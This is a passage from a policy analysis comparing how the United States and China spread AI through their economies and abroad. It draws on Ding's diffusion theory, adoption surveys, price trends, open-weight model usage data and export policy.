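These cases fit the theory, but they have other explanations too. The United States had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and oil, and Japan suffered a property crash and an ageing population. Analysts also have some freedom in choosing which technology counts as the important one. Few people in 1880 would have picked machine tools over chemicals. The book adds statistical analysis to the case studies, which helps, but there are still only three industrial revolutions to study.

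Ding's theory also describes change that takes decades. America took most of a lifetime to overtake Britain, so even if Ding is right about AI, the evidence might not be clear until the 2040s.

*China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding 2023), testimony to a congressional commission, cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in high-income countries derives from knowledge that originated abroad. If that is roughly right, a country gains a great deal from its rivals' inventions, which supports the narrative's claim that the contest isn't zero-sum. But Ding limits his claim to long-run economic growth and says it has less bearing on military power, prestige and control of supply chains, where being first may matter more.

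### China's "diffusion deficit"

Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The Soviet Union is his main example. Analysts who counted its scientific achievements overestimated its technological strength because they neglected how poorly its economy used them.

He thinks analysts make the same mistake about China. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China was far from a science and technology superpower. To support this, he sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. For example, research spending by a country's top three companies counted as innovation, and links between businesses and universities counted as diffusion. The first two rows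 below show each country's average world ranking in the two groups, so a lower number is better.

| Measure | China | United States | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 | 2020 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 | 2020 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 83rd | 16th | 2017 report |
| Companies using cloud computing | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% | 2018 |
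| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference | 29 | 159 | 2020–21 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but 20 places behind it in diffusion. The United States also ranked lower in diffusion than in innovation, but by a smaller margin.

Ding accepts that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully, but says its businesses were slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. He also found that China spent a smaller share of its economy on public education in 2018 than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share than any of them on research. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also lists regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers among the causes.

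All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and some of it now looks outdated. Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China adopts robots slowly. Ding's Senate testimony also repeated a claim he had made with two co-authors that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by "years, not months". Sixteen months after the testimony, DeepSeek's R1 was about three months behind, based on Epoch AI's scores.

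That mistake concerned innovation, though. If China's laboratories improved while its businesses stayed the same, the diffusion deficit grew. In the Sinica podcast interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked Ding whether China's technology companies and its enthusiasm for open-source software might be closing the deficit. None of Ding's original measures can show whether they are.

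People who accept the theory therefore disagree about who is winning. The Stimson Center thinks China may be years ahead in putting AI to use. Ding advised Congress in 2023 to "keep calm", because he expected the American lead to last.

### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets out the AI Plus initiative in *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The initiative covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

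The State Council doesn't define the penetration rate or give a starting figure. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, household appliances and wearables. Depending on how officials count, China could reach 70 percent largely because people replaced their phones, even if no factory changed how it works.

The initiative's policy measures are more informative than its targets. The government plans national pilot bases where industries can try out AI applications, standardised cloud computing services, and more use of public procurement and state funds. It wants rules that allow for failed experiments, and it asks universities to consider giving students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. It also wants AI to go first to jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and officials to assess the risk to employment. Several of these measures address weaknesses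 that Ding identified, particularly in training ordinary workers and linking education with industry.

AI Plus also supports AI chips, very large computing clusters and research on new model designs, so Beijing seems to want both diffusion and progress at the frontier. It also seems to expect that demand from users will help pay for research.

Ministries have since issued plans for particular sectors. The industry plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University centre), provides for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" that others can copy, or about one in 500 of China's larger industrial companies. The energy plan, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), promises research platforms and training bases for people who understand both AI and energy. The *"AI + Education" Action Plan*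 covers schools and universities. These documents show that the bureaucracy is acting on AI Plus, but not that the plans have been carried out.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. DigiChina notes that it is the first since the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, the plan puts the broad use of practical AI ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. The order of the chapters gives this interpretation some support. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the part on industry begins with upgrading traditional industries before turning to new ones.

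Other parts sound more like an innovation race. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" in support of AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*, which relays a Reuters report on the draft, describes an AI Plus programme for manufacturing, health care and education, as well as support for open-source communities.

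The draft's main numerical target is for core digital industries to reach 12.5 percent of the economy by 2030, compared with 10 percent by 2025 in the previous plan. These industries make electronics and software and run telecom networks. Their share could rise because China exports more phones, even if its hospitals and steelworks use no more AI than before. The target therefore measures the production of technology much better than its diffusion.

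Rebecca Arcesati, of the Berlin research institute MERICS, predicted that the plan would bet heavily on AI systems such as robots and humanoids. She warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the all-in approach doesn't guarantee success. One risk is that local officials, who have reasons to please Beijing, will buy whatever counts as AI whether or not anybody needs it.

### How many people and businesses use AI

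The best American series comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. When it began asking about AI in September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share reached about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover AI in "any of its business functions" (quoted in Federal Reserve, 2026). The figure jumped to 17.3 percent because of the new wording, not a sudden change in what businesses did.

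On the new question, the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over that period, between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. By early October, 24.6 percent were using it, slightly more than businesses had forecast, according to figures relayed in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

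Large companies use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates that an average of 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. The national figure is therefore higher when businesses are weighted by their number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of businesses used AI around the end of 2025, and that they employed 32 percent of workers.

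Surveys of other groups found higher rates of AI use at about the same time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI.

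China's best-known official figure on the spread of AI is the number of people who use generative AI. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, reported 249 million users in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million, or 42.8 percent of the population, in December 2025. The number grew fastest in the first half of 2025, after DeepSeek became famous and before the government issued AI Plus, so the programme can't have caused most of the increase.

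Microsoft researchers have published one of the few estimates of AI use that apply a single method to both countries. They estimate that about 28 percent of working-age people in the United States and 16 percent in China used AI in the second half of 2025. The estimates are based largely on data from Microsoft's own products. Chinese users mostly rely on Chinese apps, which Microsoft can't observe directly, so its figure for China is probably too low.

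| Who counts as a user | Country | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI to produce goods or services | US | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| Businesses using AI in any function | US | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employees | US | Around the end of 2025 | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | US | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms whose executives report active use | US, UK, Germany, Australia | Early 2026 | 69% |
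| People using generative AI | China | December 2025 | 42.8% |
| Working-age people, Microsoft's estimate | US | Second half of 2025 | About 28% |
| Working-age people, Microsoft's estimate | China | Second half of 2025 | About 16% |

A writer could make either country look well ahead by choosing which rows to cite. Comparing China's 42.8 percent with the American 24.6 percent would favor China, but the first figure includes students who ask a chatbot for help with homework, while the second counts only businesses. None of these figures shows whether Chinese businesses use AI more than American ones, which is the comparison that matters for Ding's theory.

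The American figures may also become harder to compare over time. Willison reports that the Census survey now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following a September 2026 order. If the new term changes how businesses understand the question, the series will have a second break within about a year.

### AI prices since 2021

A follower that spreads AI widely needs it to be cheap, and its price is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. They estimate that the price of computing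 fell a sixth as fast, and that the price of electricity in the century to 1973 fell a fifty-fourth as fast.

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) identifies the cheapest model that reached each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and estimates that the price of reaching a given score has fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates, made with other methods, that range from about a threefold to a thousandfold fall a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Some of the fall may also come from investors temporarily subsidising customers.

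The price falls fastest just after a new ability appears, by 66 percent a quarter. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 at launch costs about $12 six months later (100 × 0.34²). This helps followers and anyone with a limited budget, because a company that waits six months, the usual Western estimate of China's lag, saves almost 90 percent of the price.

*The Price of Progress* finds that running frontier models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because developers keep using more computation to get better results. Countries that compete by diffusion can avoid this expense only as long as slightly older capabilities are good enough.

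### When wide use beats a better model

A country with worse AI could gain more from it than the leading country if it uses AI more widely. Suppose AI makes its users 20% more productive in the leading country, where a quarter of the economy uses it. The whole economy gains 20% × 25% = 5%. In the other country, AI makes its users only 15% more productive, but half the economy uses it, so the whole economy gains 15% × 50% = 7.5%.

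The result reverses if the leader's models improve fast enough.

| Change | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% × 25% = 5% | 15% × 50% = 7.5% |
| Leader's users gain 30% | 30% × 25% = 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Leader's users gain 40% | 40% × 25% = 10% | 7.5% |
| Users' gains double in both countries | 40% × 25% = 10% | 30% × 50% = 15% |
| Leader's adoption also reaches 50% | 20% × 50% = 10% | 7.5% |

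With half the follower's adoption, the leader comes out ahead only if its users gain more than twice as much as the follower's users. If the follower stays six months behind, this requires users' gains to more than double every six months. Gains that started at 20 percent would have to exceed 160 percent after a year and a half, which no technology has produced across a whole economy. The last row shows a more ordinary way for the leader to win, in which it only has to catch up in adoption while keeping the better models.

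The multiplication also overstates the benefit of wide adoption. The first businesses to adopt AI are probably those that benefit most, so the average gain should fall as less suitable ones join. A government that pushes adoption with targets could lower the average further by bringing in businesses that had good reasons not to adopt AI.

### What a diffusion strategy would do

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes AI competition as a "diffusion marathon" and proposes a national strategy for spreading AI through the American economy. It argues that American national security officials are preparing for the wrong race, a sprint of a few years to introduce artificial general intelligence first.

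Such a strategy might include the measures Ding recommends. He wants more support for community colleges, which could train the people who install and adapt AI in ordinary companies, and funding for applied technology centres and field services to help small businesses adopt it. The United States has a precedent in its agricultural extension service, which has sent advisers to show farmers how to use new methods since 1914, on the theory that university research improves farming only when farmers apply it.

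He also proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, to give legislators a more balanced view of China's strengths. He complains that Washington's usual answer for any strategic technology is more research spending, and he rejects the claim that American regulation would let China race ahead.

In the Census figures, small businesses use AI much less than large ones, which is a reason to help them first. But a government that wanted the quickest gain in output might do better to help large companies use AI more intensively, because they already have the staff and data. Field services for small businesses are easier to justify if the aim is to spread the benefits widely, or if small businesses are missing out because they lack information and not because AI is of little use to them.

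None of these measures requires the United States to hold China back. But diffusion still depends on chips, because running models for millions of businesses takes a lot of compute. American chip controls could therefore slow AI Plus as well as frontier research, though models that need less compute would reduce the effect.

### Use without much productivity

A country can reach high adoption and still gain little. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. More than two thirds of executives used AI themselves, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, well below the 5 and 7.5 percent in the example above.

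Similarly, Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau survey ending in February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months. The rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. This is partly unsurprising because most businesses weren't using AI, but the share reporting no change was slightly higher than two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used it.

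Ding would expect this. Factories with electric motors also gained little until their owners reorganised them. But small effects today are equally consistent with AI being overrated, and the theory gives no date by which the gains should appear.

Cheap models don't solve the problem either. If an AI system drafts a contract for a cent and a lawyer spends an hour checking it, a 13-fold fall in the price of the draft saves less than a cent. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. As long as models fall short of that standard, much of the cost of using AI is paying people to check its work.

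### Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

The most serious objection to the diffusion narrative is that AI may help to improve itself in a way that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the electric motor, didn't. AI now does a growing share of AI research. If this lets the leading country keep widening its lead, its users could gain so much more from AI than the follower's users that the follower couldn't make up the difference through wider adoption.

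Defenders of the narrative can answer that the difference is smaller than it looks. Machine tools made better machine tools, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades, yet both technologies spread slowly. More importantly, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people, organisations and institutions limit the speed of diffusion, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't produce equally fast change outside it.

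This reply has force because a user's total delay includes both the lag in developing a model and the time taken to adopt it. Suppose an American hospital takes 24 months to put a new model into use. A Chinese hospital takes 12 months, but Chinese models are six months behind. The Chinese hospital is then using abilities that first appeared 18 months ago, while the American hospital's are 24 months old. If AI starts to improve twice as fast in both countries, the Chinese hospital's advantage grows, because each month of delay then leaves a hospital further behind the newest models. The American hospital will have the newer abilities only if the lag between the models exceeds 12 months or if it adopts them faster.

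A runaway American lead could push the lag past 12 months, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. AI agents might also shorten the delays in adoption, because a system that can learn a hospital's procedures the way a new employee does would require less reorganisation than electric motors did.

The reply is weakest where a new ability needs almost no adoption. A developer can use its best model for its own research on the day it finishes training, and an intelligence agency could use a newly discovered flaw in encryption without retraining a workforce. The whole six months counts in such cases, which are also close to the areas, above all military power, where Ding himself says his theory has less to offer.

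## American and Chinese AI in other countries

American and Chinese companies also compete for users in other countries. Under the diffusion game narrative, one side's success there need not hurt the other. For example, if a Kenyan hospital works better with a Chinese model, Kenya and its trading partners gain. American officials mostly see the competition as a fight over markets. In IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), Commerce Department official David Fogel calls AI exports "a race America has to win". So far, Chinese models seem to be used more, while American models seem to bring in more money.

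### Why open-weight models spread

To use a closed model, a developer usually pays its owner for every request and sends the data to a server the owner controls. A developer can download an open-weight model once, usually without a licence fee, and the company that made the model can't switch off that copy. The developer can also train it further on local data without sending the data to anyone else.

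Users saw the value of that last advantage in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for everyone three days after its release. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) describes the shutdown from an African perspective, as a foreign government cutting off a service "with no notice and no appeal".

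Open-weight models still cost money to run. Renting one AI chip at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) puts the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $11.25 per million tokens (word fragments) and that of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at $1.71. If each exchange with a user takes 1,000 tokens, renting a chip to run a small open model is cheaper than using GPT-5.5 only above about 4,300 exchanges a day, and cheaper than paying someone else to run Kimi only above about 28,000. Small services therefore often save money by paying a hosting company, and these companies have to compete on price because anyone can host an open-weight model.

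Companies that publish their models' parameters give up licence fees but gain in other ways. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when developers run its Qwen models on its servers. Outside developers also write tools for a popular model and find its faults. Publishing the parameters helps a Chinese company reach customers who will not send their data to a server in China. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of their models closed, became more open in the months after R1 made DeepSeek famous.

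American chipmakers publish AI models partly to advertise their hardware. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, many of them tuned to run well on their own chips, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

### What the usage figures measure

Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reports that the Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by spring 2026.

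Another measure is the number of derivatives, which are models made by adapting or compressing an existing one. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) reports that Qwen had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000, perhaps because it counts other platforms too.

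For paid use, the best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. In the week ending 22 November 2026, six of its nine most used models were Chinese (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). But customers spent more on American models for demanding work. In programming, the largest category of spending, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of the money and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent (陈, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, 2026).

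| Measure | Chinese models | American models | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, spring 2026 | 41% | A smaller share | Closed models, and whether anyone uses the file |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 | Qwen: 151,448 | Google: 82,506; Meta: about 58,000 | Whether anyone uses the derivatives |
| Tokens from OpenRouter's top nine models, one week in November | 111 trillion | 19 trillion | Apps, downloaded copies and direct sales by developers |
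| OpenRouter spending on writing software, top two models | 10.1% | 22% | The same, and all other tasks |

Downloads are a particularly rough guide to use. An automated system may download the same small model every day, while one download of a large model may serve a million people. 腾讯科技 also reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent.

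Token counts give more weight to cheap models that do repetitive work. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that agents sent 79 percent of the platform's tokens in November but made 21 percent of the requests. Agents usually resend their earlier instructions and results to the model at every step, so their average request in October was 24 times as long as a person's.

Open-weight models handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week of November, but closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about ten times as much on average. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) also reports that seven Chinese developers supplied 83 percent of the open-weight tokens.

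None of these figures shows where the users are. A company in California that runs Qwen adds to the Chinese total just as one in Nairobi does, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the rest of the world.

### The American AI export programme

In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad as a complete package. The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Each package has five layers: computing (chips, servers and cloud services), data systems, models, security and applications. A consortium of companies offers all five together, so a foreign health ministry, for example, could buy a working system without assembling the parts itself. The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme, wants the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards,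 and values".

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 2026 deadline, three times as many as officials had expected. On 16 November the department chose 33 consortia for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program. American trade officials will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the chosen consortia also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

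The programme had produced little in sales by early December. According to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), the chosen companies get government support, not a contract. Commerce doesn't appear to have announced any sale from the menu, which is unsurprising three weeks after it picked the sellers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) does announce a deal that allows exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar. But that deal permits chip exports, and Qatar would probably have wanted the chips without a menu.

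A long list of sales wouldn't prove that the programme works. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so one more such customer would be weak evidence that the programme had helped. A sale to a government that had been about to choose a Chinese supplier would be much stronger evidence.

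Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal that includes only the layers the buyer needs. Commerce seems to expect that some buyers won't want everything from one consortium.

### How African developers choose a model

In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Munga (2026) argues that Washington is racing to build the most advanced models and missing a second race over whose models the world uses. According to Munga, African developers choose models based on price, access and control. Many have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but Munga sees them as "choosing what China offers" rather than choosing China, and they might choose differently if American companies offered something competitive.

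The main example is Sunflower, a language model from Uganda that works in several languages. Its developer built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones, and they can learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read well.

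Each of the three considerations played a part:

- **Price** includes running the model for years. A model on a user's own phone needs no rented chip, so the developer doesn't pay more each time someone asks a question.
- **Access** depends on whether people can use the model with the devices, connections and reading skills they have. A frontier model that works only over a fast connection may be useless in a village.
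- **Control** means being able to adapt the model and keep using it whatever its maker does. Both Qwen and Gemma allow this.

The developer moved from a Chinese model to an American one but stayed with open weights, which suggests that openness mattered more than where the model came from. This is only one case, though, and a bank or a government ministry might find switching harder than a small language project does.

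Control also depends on where the data go and who owns the model. ICTworks gives the example of a health worker in Rwanda who uses a small model on a $40 phone. Running the model locally is a sensible design, but Rwanda gains little control if patients' data still leave the country and the vendor owns the parameters.

### Lock-in or easy switching

Some people think adoption gives the supplier lasting power. In their view, engineers learn one supplier's tools, agencies write their rules around its products, and later purchases have to work with earlier ones, so the supplier can raise prices, set technical standards or threaten to withdraw. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* treats each adoption of a Chinese model as a building block in "a Sinocentric digital order".

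In the other reading, customers use several suppliers and switch when a better offer appears. According to the Lowy Institute, Airbnb's customer service agent uses 13 models, including Qwen, which the company's chief executive called "fast and cheap". Many companies now send easy questions to cheap models and only hard ones to expensive models. OpenRouter's rankings also change quickly. Only one of its nine most used models was Chinese in November 2025, but six were a year later. Customers who moved to Chinese models within months could presumably move back as fast, although OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

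Both readings are partly right because they fit different products.

| What a country adopts | What the supplier can do later | How hard it is to switch |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre with the supplier's chips | Refuse upgrades, repairs and new chips | Hard for years, since the building and chips are expensive |
| A closed model | Raise the price or cut off access overnight | Weeks or months of adapting and retesting |
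| An open-weight model | Stop publishing new versions | Easier, because the old copy works in the meantime |
| A complete package | All of the above, depending on its contents | Hardest, if the parts work only together |

Chinese open-weight models therefore give Beijing little leverage, and the strongest example of a supplier cutting off a model's foreign users is American.

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Joe Biden, said in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that he worries Chinese models used worldwide will carry the Chinese Communist Party's values. Developers can retrain an open-weight model to answer differently about Taiwan, for example, but many won't check its answers, and their users may never notice. A model can influence people this way as long as they keep using it, even if they aren't locked in.

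Whether the contest is zero-sum depends on what each side wants from it. Competition for market share is always zero-sum, but competition for revenue has not been, at least on OpenRouter, where total spending grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026. Closed models, most of them American, received three quarters of the November spending, which was about six times everything spent on the platform in January. American companies have therefore earned far more there even as Chinese models took over most of the traffic. That may not last, since spending has not kept pace with use since October.

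Each side also gains from the other's products. Most American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. An American company that starts from a free Chinese model saves the cost of training its own.

### Kahl's forecast of an uneven order

Kahl expects neither country to win outright. In his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he forecasts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories. He argues that the two countries compete in several fields, including frontier models, compute, global standards and robots, and that an edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in the others.

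He published this in January 2026, and OpenRouter's figures since then closely match it. Chinese models process most of the tokens, while American models earn most of the money. OpenRouter is only one platform, but its customers can choose freely between Chinese and American models.

Kahl also warned that selling advanced American chips to China could bring about this division. But sales of Nvidia's H200 chips can't have caused Chinese models to take the weekly lead on OpenRouter, which happened around the beginning of May, because Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries only in August. Compute still mattered, since Chinese companies had other chips, including some they rented abroad.

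The division could also fade. American developers have begun to compete on price, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra were among the nine most used models in that November week. Chinese developers could lose their main attraction if cheap American models keep improving. If Chinese models become good enough for the most demanding work, customers who now pay ten times as much per token for American models could switch to them.

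### Chip sales, open releases and aid

People who think buyers get locked in to a chip supplier would sell American chips abroad before Huawei can sell its own, and would attach conditions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended supporting exports to a few emerging markets, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In return, the buyers would align with American export controls and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. People who think buyers can switch easily would treat chips more like ordinary trade, and worry that such conditions would drive customers away. The first group has the better argument, because a country that has filled a data centre with one supplier's chips can't easily replace them for years.

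If open releases create lock-in, the United States needs its own open-weight models so that foreign developers build on them instead of Qwen. In August 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering ways to encourage this, according to CEPA. The United States could also restrict Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the White House was considering sanctions on several of them (The National (2026)). Sanctions could limit their use in the United States but would have little effect on copies already running abroad, for example in Kampala.

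If users switch easily between models, American companies mainly need to publish models that suit those users, as Google did with Gemma. These models wouldn't have to match the largest Chinese ones, since small models account for most downloads. Publishing a model with a dangerous ability carries the same risk whether or not users switch easily.

Aid could help a supplier enter a new market. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics. China has had a plan since 2024 to share models, expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries. If countries become locked in to a supplier, such programmes win customers for decades, and a rival should offer its own. If countries can switch, donors would do better to pay for electricity, training and recordings of local languages, all of which are useful with any model. These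 would also help a country negotiate with suppliers, because it could credibly threaten to leave.

### Promoting exports while restricting them

The Commerce Department named its 33 consortia at almost the same time as it made public its rule on rented computing, which requires licences for chips going to five countries. Two of those countries, Brazil and Indonesia, were among the markets where the Carnegie Endowment wanted Washington to focus its support. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the American export control system.

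The rule's exemption for American companies lets Washington pursue both policies, but it appeals less to an Indonesian government that wants a local company to own the data centre. For now, such a government has few alternatives, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. American leverage over chips should therefore last until Chinese production grows, but using it heavily now would give buyers a reason to switch to Chinese chips when they can.

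Buyers of AI models already have an alternative. An article on African AI policy in Zawya advises governments to "keep credible options if access is restricted or withdrawn", and the obvious option is an open-weight model run on local machines. The US government could make its packages more appealing by promising never to cut off a hospital or tax office without notice, but it would then give up some of the control that its export rules are meant to provide.
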